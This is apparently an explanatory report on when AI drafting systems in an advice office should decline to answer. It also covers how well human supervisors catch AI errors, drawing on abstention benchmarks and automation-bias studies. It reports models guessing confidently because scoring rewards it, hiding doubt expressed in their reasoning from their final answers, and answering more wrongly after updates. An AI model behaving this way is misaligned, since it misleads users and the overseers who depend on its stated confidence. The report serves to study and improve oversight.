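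An office can measure how often its own citations hold up without using automatic judges. Someone opens the cited page for each of 300 claims from recent drafts and marks whether the page establishes the claim. If 90% pass, the true rate is probably within three or four points of that, and the failures will show whether the errors come from the search or the writing. To find omitted exceptions, the same person has to answer some of the questions from the sources before looking at the draft.

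## How systems decide to decline, and how declining is tested

The second premise of the safety argument is that the system declines when it is likely to be wrong. The software must therefore estimate how likely an error is, and the office must decide how much risk to accept. Declining can also be justified when the model would probably be right.

### Four reasons for giving no draft

Take Rent Support again, the invented benefit with a limit on working hours. A system might give an adviser no draft because the sources lack the answer, the question is ambiguous, the question is out of scope, or the model is unsure:

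| Reason | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The sources lack the answer | The adviser asks how to count hours on a zero-hours contract, and the guide covers only fixed hours. | List the pages found and pass the question to a specialist. |
| The question is ambiguous | The adviser asks whether the client will "lose her benefit", and the client receives two. | Ask which benefit the adviser means. |
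| The question is out of scope | The adviser asks what the client can take for her back pain. | Explain what the service covers and where else to ask. |
| The model is unsure | Two pages seem to apply, and they give different limits. | Send both pages to the supervisor without a draft. |

A single confidence number suits only the last row. The model may well be right about back pain, so a threshold high enough to block that draft would also block most good drafts about benefits. It may also answer confidently about zero-hours contracts from its training data, with no page for the supervisor to check. If the model takes "her benefit" to mean Rent Support, it can be highly confident in its answer to a question the adviser may not have asked. If its confidence is low, a supervisor receives a question that the adviser could have clarified in a few words.

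Checking for each reason separately makes more sense. The software can compare the question with a list of permitted subjects, ask for any missing detail, run the search, test whether the passages found are sufficient, and only then write a draft and estimate whether it is right. If the software records which check stopped each question, the office can also see whether it needs another page in the collection or a better model.

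Models often miss ambiguity on their own. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and an incomplete version that left out its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They were wrong in 39.1% of their answers to the clear versions and 52.0% of their answers to the incomplete ones. Only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

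*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that plan actions for robots. Given a picture and an instruction, the models seldom declined, and they did so mostly because the object named in the instruction was missing from the picture. They were less likely to detect that the instruction could refer to several objects.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *k*, and declining is worth 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, then answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. This is positive when

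*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The rule for when to decline goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters in the 1950s. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and at 20 times it is about 95%.

A reviewer lowers the threshold, because some wrong drafts will never get out. Let *b* be the benefit of a right draft, *h* the harm from a released error, *r* the cost of an error that the reviewer catches, and *m* the miss rate. A wrong draft then costs *h* with probability *m* and *r* with probability 1 − *m*, so the system should show a draft when

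*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × (*m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *r*)

With *b* = 1, *h* = 20 and *r* = 1, a caught error wastes about as much of the supervisor's time as a right draft saves. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors, the average loss from a wrong draft is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the confidence threshold is 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.74. If she misses 60%, the average loss is 12.4 and the threshold rises to 0.93, so the system should decline more often when review is weaker.

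An office therefore can't set its threshold properly until it has measured its miss rate. It might assume that supervisors catch nearly everything and show drafts at 0.74 confidence when it should require 0.93. The miss rate can also differ between kinds of question. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 20% of errors on routine questions and 80% on hard ones, which would give thresholds of 0.83 and 0.94.

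The values of *b*, *h* and *r* are judgements about harm and time, and people will disagree about them. The formula assumes that the supervisor approves every correct draft. If she sometimes rejects one, *b* is smaller and the threshold is higher.

### Where the confidence number comes from

The threshold rules need a value for *p*, and developers have several ways to estimate it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a draft gives a limit of 16 hours, the software can look up the probability of "16" at that point and compare it with the probability of "12". This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But the probabilities are for particular wordings, so if a right answer has many possible phrasings, each can have a low probability. A long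 draft has a tiny probability however accurate it is. Some services don't supply the probabilities. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the service returned an empty field on every call.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities should be close to calibrated after the first stage of training, meaning that they match how often the text is right. Later training can reduce calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before the later training and noticeably less so afterwards.

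The software can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This can be done with any model, but the answer is itself generated text, and the model may produce "90%" because people often write it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question, and others in which the right prompt or extra training improved it.

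Hedged wording is an even weaker signal. Sadi and colleagues recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so an office that declined only hedged drafts would let all of those through to the reviewer.

Part of the problem may be that models don't always express the uncertainty they represent internally. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline when it isn't. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Developers can train a small program to read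 such internal signals, but an office that uses a model over the internet usually can't access them.

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see whether the answers agree. The software has to compare meanings, since "16 hours a week" and "sixteen hours weekly" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers that imply one another and measuring how widely they spread across the groups:

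*H* = −Σ *q* ln *q*

where *q* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers give the same limit, *H* is 0. If seven say 16 hours, two say 12 and one says 20, *H* is about 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The method detects invented details well when the invention varies from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, and it requires many times as much computing as a single draft.

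A test of evidence sufficiency checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question, without considering the draft. A system called CORA does this. This kind of test can stop the zero-hours draft even if the model has an answer in memory.

Finally, a separate program can read the question, the passages and the draft, and estimate whether the draft is right. An office can train or adjust this checker on its own graded drafts, so the score reflects the mistakes its system makes. Verma found that citation checkers that caught more errors also flagged more good work, and a general-purpose model used as the checker has the same weakness.

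These methods address different faults, so developers often combine them. None helps much when an official page is wrong or incomplete.

### Calibration and the risk-coverage curve

A confidence score should be calibrated, so that about 90% of the drafts scored at 0.9 are correct. It should also rank correct drafts above incorrect ones. A score can do either without the other. If 70% of drafts are correct and every draft gets a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which drafts to decline. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

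To test a score, people grade a sample of drafts without seeing the scores. The system has to write drafts for the questions it would normally decline as well, or nobody can tell whether it was right to decline them. The graders then sort the drafts from the highest score to the lowest. Here are ten invented ones:

| Draft | Confidence | Grade | Coverage if the system stops here | Error rate among drafts shown |
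|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.96 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.94 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| D | 0.92 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.88 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| G | 0.75 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| H | 0.65 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| I | 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| J | 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" is the error rate among the drafts shown. At a threshold of 0.74, the system shows drafts A to G, one of which is wrong. At 0.93, it shows only A, B and C, which are all correct, but it declines four other correct drafts to remove the three wrong ones.

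Declining more drafts doesn't always lower the error rate. Raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.90 removes E, F and G, which are all correct, so the error rate among the remaining drafts rises from 14% to 25%. With thousands of drafts, the error rate changes more smoothly as the threshold rises, but it still falls slowly wherever the score doesn't reliably rank correct drafts above incorrect ones.

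The average score in the table is 0.79, but only 70% of the drafts are right, so the scores are a little too high overall. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right draft scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The right draft scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs of right and wrong drafts, for an AUROC of 0.76. The hedging that Sadi and colleagues recorded had an AUROC of 0.56.

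### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods replace the assumption that a score is calibrated with a test on graded examples. Suppose an office wants at most 5% of questions to end in a wrong draft. It runs *n* past questions through the system, grades the drafts, and picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong drafts shown + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 999 graded questions, the threshold may let through up to 49 wrong drafts. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next draft being wrong. With fewer than 19 graded questions, no threshold meets the condition, and the system has to decline every question until someone grades more.

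The probability that the next question leads to a wrong draft is then at most 5%. This holds however poor the confidence score is, because a poor score makes the system decline more often. The guarantee depends on the new question and the graded ones being exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. This assumption fails whenever a benefit rule changes, a new group of clients arrives or advisers begin to word their questions differently. The office then has to grade new drafts and reset the threshold.

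The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If coverage is 50%, as many as 10% of the drafts shown could be wrong. Other versions of the method limit the error rate among the drafts shown. Either way, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of question, so a system could meet it with almost no errors on routine questions and many on disability benefits.

### Why models guess

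Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", which is why Kalai and colleagues expect guessing to survive later training. They describe two models with the same knowledge, one that declines when unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher, so a developer who picks models by score will pick it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This reverses Chow's rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. Some national exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE for engineering applicants and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues expect a few specialised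 hallucination tests to have little influence, so they want the rule added to the tests that developers already compete on.

An office could test its system by asking it the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and checking whether coverage falls and accuracy rises as the threshold increases. Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if its answers at each threshold are right often enough, even if it doesn't report a confidence number.

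Human graders can also reward guessing. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters marked many sensible requests for clarification as wrong answers. They agreed closely with each other, and an audit found the problem only because it compared their labels with the written instructions. The audit changed 247 labels.

The scoring argument explains why developers have had little reason to train models to decline. It doesn't establish how much models guess because of scoring and how much because unanswerable questions are hard to recognise.

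### Tests of whether models decline

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 sets of questions that include over 35,000 unanswerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, depends on personal opinion, contains a false assumption, concerns events after the model's training, has an unclear meaning or comes with a text that lacks a necessary detail. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines. A second language model judges whether the first declined, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

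The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. They did well on some questions with no known answer and badly on most other kinds. On one set of medical questions with missing details, recall was close to zero. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. In one family of openly available models, further training made the models better at most kinds of declining but worse at declining when the supplied text lacked a necessary detail. That result is a concern for an office that relies on retrieval, because the supplied text will lack necessary details when the search misses the right page.

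Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models gave more accurate answers but declined 24% less on average. They often made up the missing detail, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its declining either stayed the same or got worse. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* found that the newer GPT-5.4 models also declined less at higher reasoning settings.

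When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the models a prompt that described situations in which to decline, both kinds of model declined more often, with no large increase in unnecessary declining. The researchers doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem. The benchmark is lenient for an advice office because it counts an answer with caveats as declining, while a supervisor would still have to check such an answer as a draft.

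The most recent test shows how much current models differ. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, which the models could not consult. Every question had an option to abstain. In one version the right answer was among the choices, and in the other a wrong answer took its place. Eight models answered each version three times at a high reasoning setting. These are the results for six of them, with a last column calculated from the published rates:

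| Model | Declined, right answer offered | Declined, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every decline in the first column as a mistake, because a right answer was available. That seems too harsh, since a model that hasn't learned an obscure finding ought to decline whether or not the right option is on the list. Per 100 questions with the right answer offered, Astra gave about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. Astra did better unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one, and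 in advice work the harm is surely greater than that. Sonnet 5 declined nearly half the questions but was right no more often on the rest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which answered almost every question. Either Sonnet 5 declined the wrong questions, or it had less knowledge of the Arctic.

Removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only about five percentage points on average across the eight models. Even Astra, which was right on 92% of the questions it answered when a right option was available, picked a wrong option on 26% of the questions without one. It was much better at selecting questions it could answer than at detecting that none of the options was true. Software wrote and validated the questions, and no Arctic specialist checked them, so some of the answers marked right may be wrong.

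### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some developers and testing companies now use scores that penalize wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the other 9%.

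Much of this large improvement comes from gains in the models' knowledge. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate at 4%. The hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model could reach 0% by declining every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate.

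The benchmark adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *k* = 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. An office with a higher *k* might choose a different model. At *k* = 20, Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, would score −161. A hypothetical model with 50 right and 2 wrong would score 10, although on the benchmark it would score 48 to Fable 5.2's 67. These scores don't include the effects of a reviewer or a set of documents to search, either of which would change them.

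Model updates can also change how readily a system answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. This amounted to about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level. For any office where an error does more harm than a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 was the worse choice. Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. An office that sets its threshold for one model has to grade drafts again when the supplier replaces that model.

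### What declining costs

GOV.UK Chat, a large service that answers the public without a reviewer, draws only on published government guidance and is designed to decline other questions. During the trial on the website, the Government Digital Service noticed that the system also failed to answer some in-scope questions because of how people had worded them. The team then had it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

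That leaves 12 in every 100 without an answer. Some of those people will search the website or call a department, and others will give up. The worst affected are probably people who don't know the official terms for what they need. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the service doesn't offer. The team is working on a way to transfer people to departmental staff.

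In an office with a supervisor, a declined question costs time. With Caddy, an answer took about four minutes instead of ten, so declining 120 of 1,000 questions would use up about 12 hours that drafts could have saved. If nobody takes over a declined question, the cost is greater, and the threshold should be lower. Let *c* be the average cost of a wrong draft and *d* the cost of declining. The system should then show a draft when

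*p* > (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and a miss rate of 10%, *c* was 2.9 and the threshold was 0.74. If each declined question carries a penalty of 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.62.

The published figures do not show whether GOV.UK Chat declines the right questions, because its 90% accuracy covers only the questions it answered. If it had chosen the 12% it declined at random, its accuracy would also have been 90% had it answered everything, and declining would not have helped the people who got no answer, as a group. If most of its answers to the 12% would have been wrong, declining prevented many wrong answers. The team could find out by having the system draft answers to the declined questions and having experts grade them, without showing them to users.

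### The errors that remain

Once the system has declined the low-confidence drafts, the only wrong drafts the reviewer sees are those with high confidence scores. In the table of ten drafts, a threshold of 0.74 removes the wrong drafts scored at 0.40 and 0.65 and leaves the one at 0.92. If the score depends on consistent answers and agreement with the cited pages, the remaining wrong drafts will be consistent and agree with the cited pages. The reviewer is likely to check for the same qualities, and so may miss these errors.

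Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. In 70 of these the error is fairly obvious, and the reviewer misses 20% of such errors. In the other 30 the error is well hidden, and she misses 80%. If the system declines nothing, she releases 14 obvious errors and 24 hidden ones, a miss rate of 38%. If the system declines all 70 drafts with obvious errors, she still releases the 24 hidden ones. Declining removes 70% of the wrong drafts but only 37% of the released errors, and her miss rate rises from 38% to 80% even though she reads just as carefully.

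This weakens the fourth premise of the safety argument, that the safeguards do not fail on the same cases. It also means the threshold will be too low if the office measured its miss rate before it installed the filter. The office would put 38% into the formula and get 0.89, but the miss rate on the drafts the reviewer now sees is 80%, which gives 0.94. An experiment that plants obvious mistakes in drafts also underestimates the miss rate, because the filter would have stopped many of those drafts before they reached her.

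The filter and the reviewer miss fewer of the same errors when the filter uses information that the reviewer lacks. A supervisor sees one draft and can't tell that the model gave a different limit in three of its other nine attempts, so a filter based on repeated answers can stop a draft that looks sound to her. She may know that a rule changed last month, which agreement among the model's answers would not reveal. To estimate how often errors get past both, the office has to take drafts that passed the filter and that supervisors approved, and have someone work out the answers afresh.

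## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Drafts that pass the citation checks and the confidence threshold go to a supervisor for final approval before release. The main reason to doubt the supervisor's review is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s while studying cockpit automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

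The definition covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

If a draft about Rent Support, the invented benefit, gives a limit of 16 hours and the cited page gives 12, a supervisor who approves it makes a commission error. Another draft might give the right general limit but leave out the lower limit for people with a disability supplement. A supervisor makes an omission error if she approves that draft because it looks complete, when she would have thought of the supplement on her own. Software that checks citations can also lead to omission errors if she reads only the claims it flags.

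### From the cockpit to the clinic

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

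The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the six wrong instructions come from subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. It led the students to get about 11 more events right but about six others wrong, and students without the aid got almost all of those six right. Only one student resisted every wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

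Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other instruments, or they may look but give them less weight than the automated aid. A supervisor can fail in the same two ways, by not opening the link or by opening it and persuading herself that the page agrees with the draft.

Medical researchers later found similar errors with software that advises clinicians. Goddard reviewed 74 studies for a doctoral thesis, many of them from aviation and healthcare. Four healthcare studies, three on heart traces and one on medication orders, compared people who received wrong advice with people who received none. Those who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who received none. Goddard's pooled estimate was that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence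 interval 11% to 44%).

In another four studies, clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer system and answered again. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Goddard calls this the clearest measure of automation bias, because the first answer shows what the person thought before seeing the advice. The studies had no control group that simply answered twice, so some clinicians may have switched even without the advice. In at least two of the studies, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, by 12% to 6% in one of them.

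### The mammography experiment

The clearest early measurement with AI comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, which are breast X-rays, using the standard BI-RADS categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

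| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but about the same when it was right. Even the most experienced group correctly assessed fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

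The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones, and without unaided readings the two effects can't be separated. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have graded half of the mammograms correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and right ones raised it by about 30. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

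Studies with an unaided baseline support the main finding but disagree about the effect of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

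Unlike these radiologists, supervisors start from a finished answer and have to look on other pages for the evidence behind its several claims. Both differences could make automation bias worse with drafts, and Liu, Han and colleagues report in their review that people defer more when output is harder to verify. But a written claim can be easier to judge than a faint shadow on an X-ray, since a supervisor can see whether the cited page gives 12 hours or 16. The mammography percentages could therefore be too high or too low for an advice office.

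### Other reasons for approving a wrong draft

A supervisor may approve a wrong draft because she is complacent, anchored, ignorant of the answer or short of time. Each of these can be hard to distinguish from automation bias.

Complacency is a loss of watchfulness that grows as a system proves reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. If a supervisor stops opening links after 200 good drafts and then approves a bad one, her approval fits the definition of automation bias, but her complacency began when she stopped opening the links. A log of the links she opened would show the complacency even if every draft so far had been right, whereas a commission error can occur only when a draft is wrong.

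Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, whoever supplied it. Suppose an AI draft says that a benefit decision takes four weeks, and a supervisor who would have said twelve changes it to six. A researcher could test whether the machine's authority mattered by showing other supervisors the same draft under a colleague's name. Sánchez describes an experiment of this kind, in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether it was labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert. Much of what researchers record as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and an office would gain little by hiding which drafts a machine wrote.

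Errors caused by lack of knowledge are the ones most often mistaken for automation bias. If the draft gives last year's limit and the supervisor remembers the same figure, she would have given the wrong answer without any draft. Yet *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts automation bias whenever a trainee radiologist's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. In the four studies that Goddard pooled, this method would have put automation bias at 54%, although 42% of people made the error without advice. The supervisor's error is hard to classify because the current guide was one click away, and she might have checked it if she hadn't had a confidently worded draft in front of her.

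If a reviewer misses errors when she is short of time, whether she trusted the draft too much depends on how she used the time she had. Suppose she has two minutes for a draft with five links. She cannot open them all, so she will miss some errors however careful she is. But if she opens none and spends the two minutes improving the prose, she has trusted the draft more than the deadline required. Giving her similar drafts with no deadline would show how many of her misses were due to lack of time.

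### Why omissions are harder to notice

A supervisor can check a false statement against the cited page, or it may simply strike her as wrong. A missing exception is harder to catch because there is no sentence or link to check. Even if every claim in the draft is true and every citation sound, the client with the disability supplement will still work too many hours. To notice the gap, the supervisor has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

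The closest evidence comes from breast screening. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, discusses an experiment, published in July 2026, in which Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of people reading mammograms. Ten readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% when working without the AI and 39% when working with it.

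AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' eyes fixed on fewer points in these cases, and for less time. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract, reports 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. This difference is small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may sometimes have looked at a cancer and judged it normal. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors.

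On average, Skitka's students followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions but missed only 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. However, the gauges were on the screen throughout, so a student who glanced at the right one would see the problem. A cancer that the AI misses is likewise still on the X-ray, but an exception that a draft leaves out is nowhere on the supervisor's screen.

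### When accepting everything is reasonable

Accepting every machine draft can improve accuracy even though it catches no errors. Suppose a supervisor working from memory would answer 70% of questions correctly, while the system's drafts are right 90% of the time. If she approves every draft, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but all ten wrong drafts in every hundred are released, so the miss rate is 100%.

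If her errors and the system's are independent, 100 questions divide like this:

| | Draft right | Draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right on her own | 63 | 7 |
| Supervisor wrong on her own | 27 | 3 |

In the 34 cases where only the reviewer or only the draft is right, the draft is right 27 times. If she can rely only on her memory, she should accept the draft's answer whenever they disagree. If she always kept her own answer, accuracy would fall back to 70%.

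She can improve on 90% only if she can tell good drafts from bad ones. Let *a* be the share of the 7 wrong drafts that she corrects, and *b* the share of the 27 right drafts that she replaces with her own wrong answer. The percentage of right answers is then

90 + 7*a* − 27*b*

Her changes raise accuracy only if *a* is more than about 3.9 times *b*. If she corrects 60% of the 7 and spoils 10% of the 27, accuracy is 91.5%. If she always knew whom to believe, it would be 97%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares an experiment's results with the best possible combination of the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. Its baseline is using only one of them. A supervisor who approves everything only matches that baseline.

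Deferring to the AI is harder to justify when a reviewer can look things up. If opening the cited pages would make her right 98% of the time, her 70% accuracy from memory is irrelevant, and the question is whether preventing the extra errors is worth two more minutes per draft. Skitka's students had no good reason to defer, because their instruments were always right, but they scored 88.7 out of 100, only slightly more than the 88 they would have scored by obeying the aid every time.

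An office may still decide that a system with 90% accuracy is good enough and that checking is too expensive. It then has to use a miss rate of 100% in its calculations and stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard.

### Two reliance rates

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure them separately, researchers ask for an answer before and after the person sees the AI's. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) credits this approach to Schemmer and colleagues. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two rates, which cover only the cases where the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right:

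relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = initially right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the supervisor records her own answer to each of the 100 questions before she reads the draft. The 34 disagreements might end like this:

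| First answer | Draft | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18 out of 27, or 67%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 7, or 43%. She under-relies on the system in nine cases and over-relies on it in four. Including the 63 questions that both got right, her final accuracy is 84%, higher than her 70% alone but lower than the drafts' 90%. If she approved every draft, her relative AI reliance would be 100% and her relative self-reliance would be 0%.

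The miss rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer approves, and it differs from both of these rates. Of ten wrong drafts, she approves four after giving up her own correct answer. If she also approves the three on which she was wrong from the start, she misses seven, for a miss rate of 70%. The client gets a wrong answer in all seven cases, but automation bias would account for only the first four, and lack of knowledge for the other three.

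In an ordinary office, a supervisor reads the draft before forming her own answer, so nobody can calculate these rates from the office's records. Researchers can calculate them in experiments by having people answer before they see the draft, but committing to an answer may make people more willing to defend it. If so, experiments will overstate how self-reliant people are in the office.

### When errors are rare

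Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 drafts a day and two are wrong. A careful check of the other 98 finds nothing. She seldom learns which errors she missed, because a client who gets bad advice may never complain, or may complain months later to someone else. Opening every link takes her much longer than opening none, but the day feels no more successful. Under these conditions, she may miss a larger share of the errors than she would if they were common.

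Radiologists face the same problem when they look for rare cancers. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says behavioural research shows that people miss cases more often as a disease becomes rarer. He says about 0.4% of women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Goddard's review found some studies in which a highly but not perfectly reliable system made people complacent, and others in which people performed better with a less reliable one.

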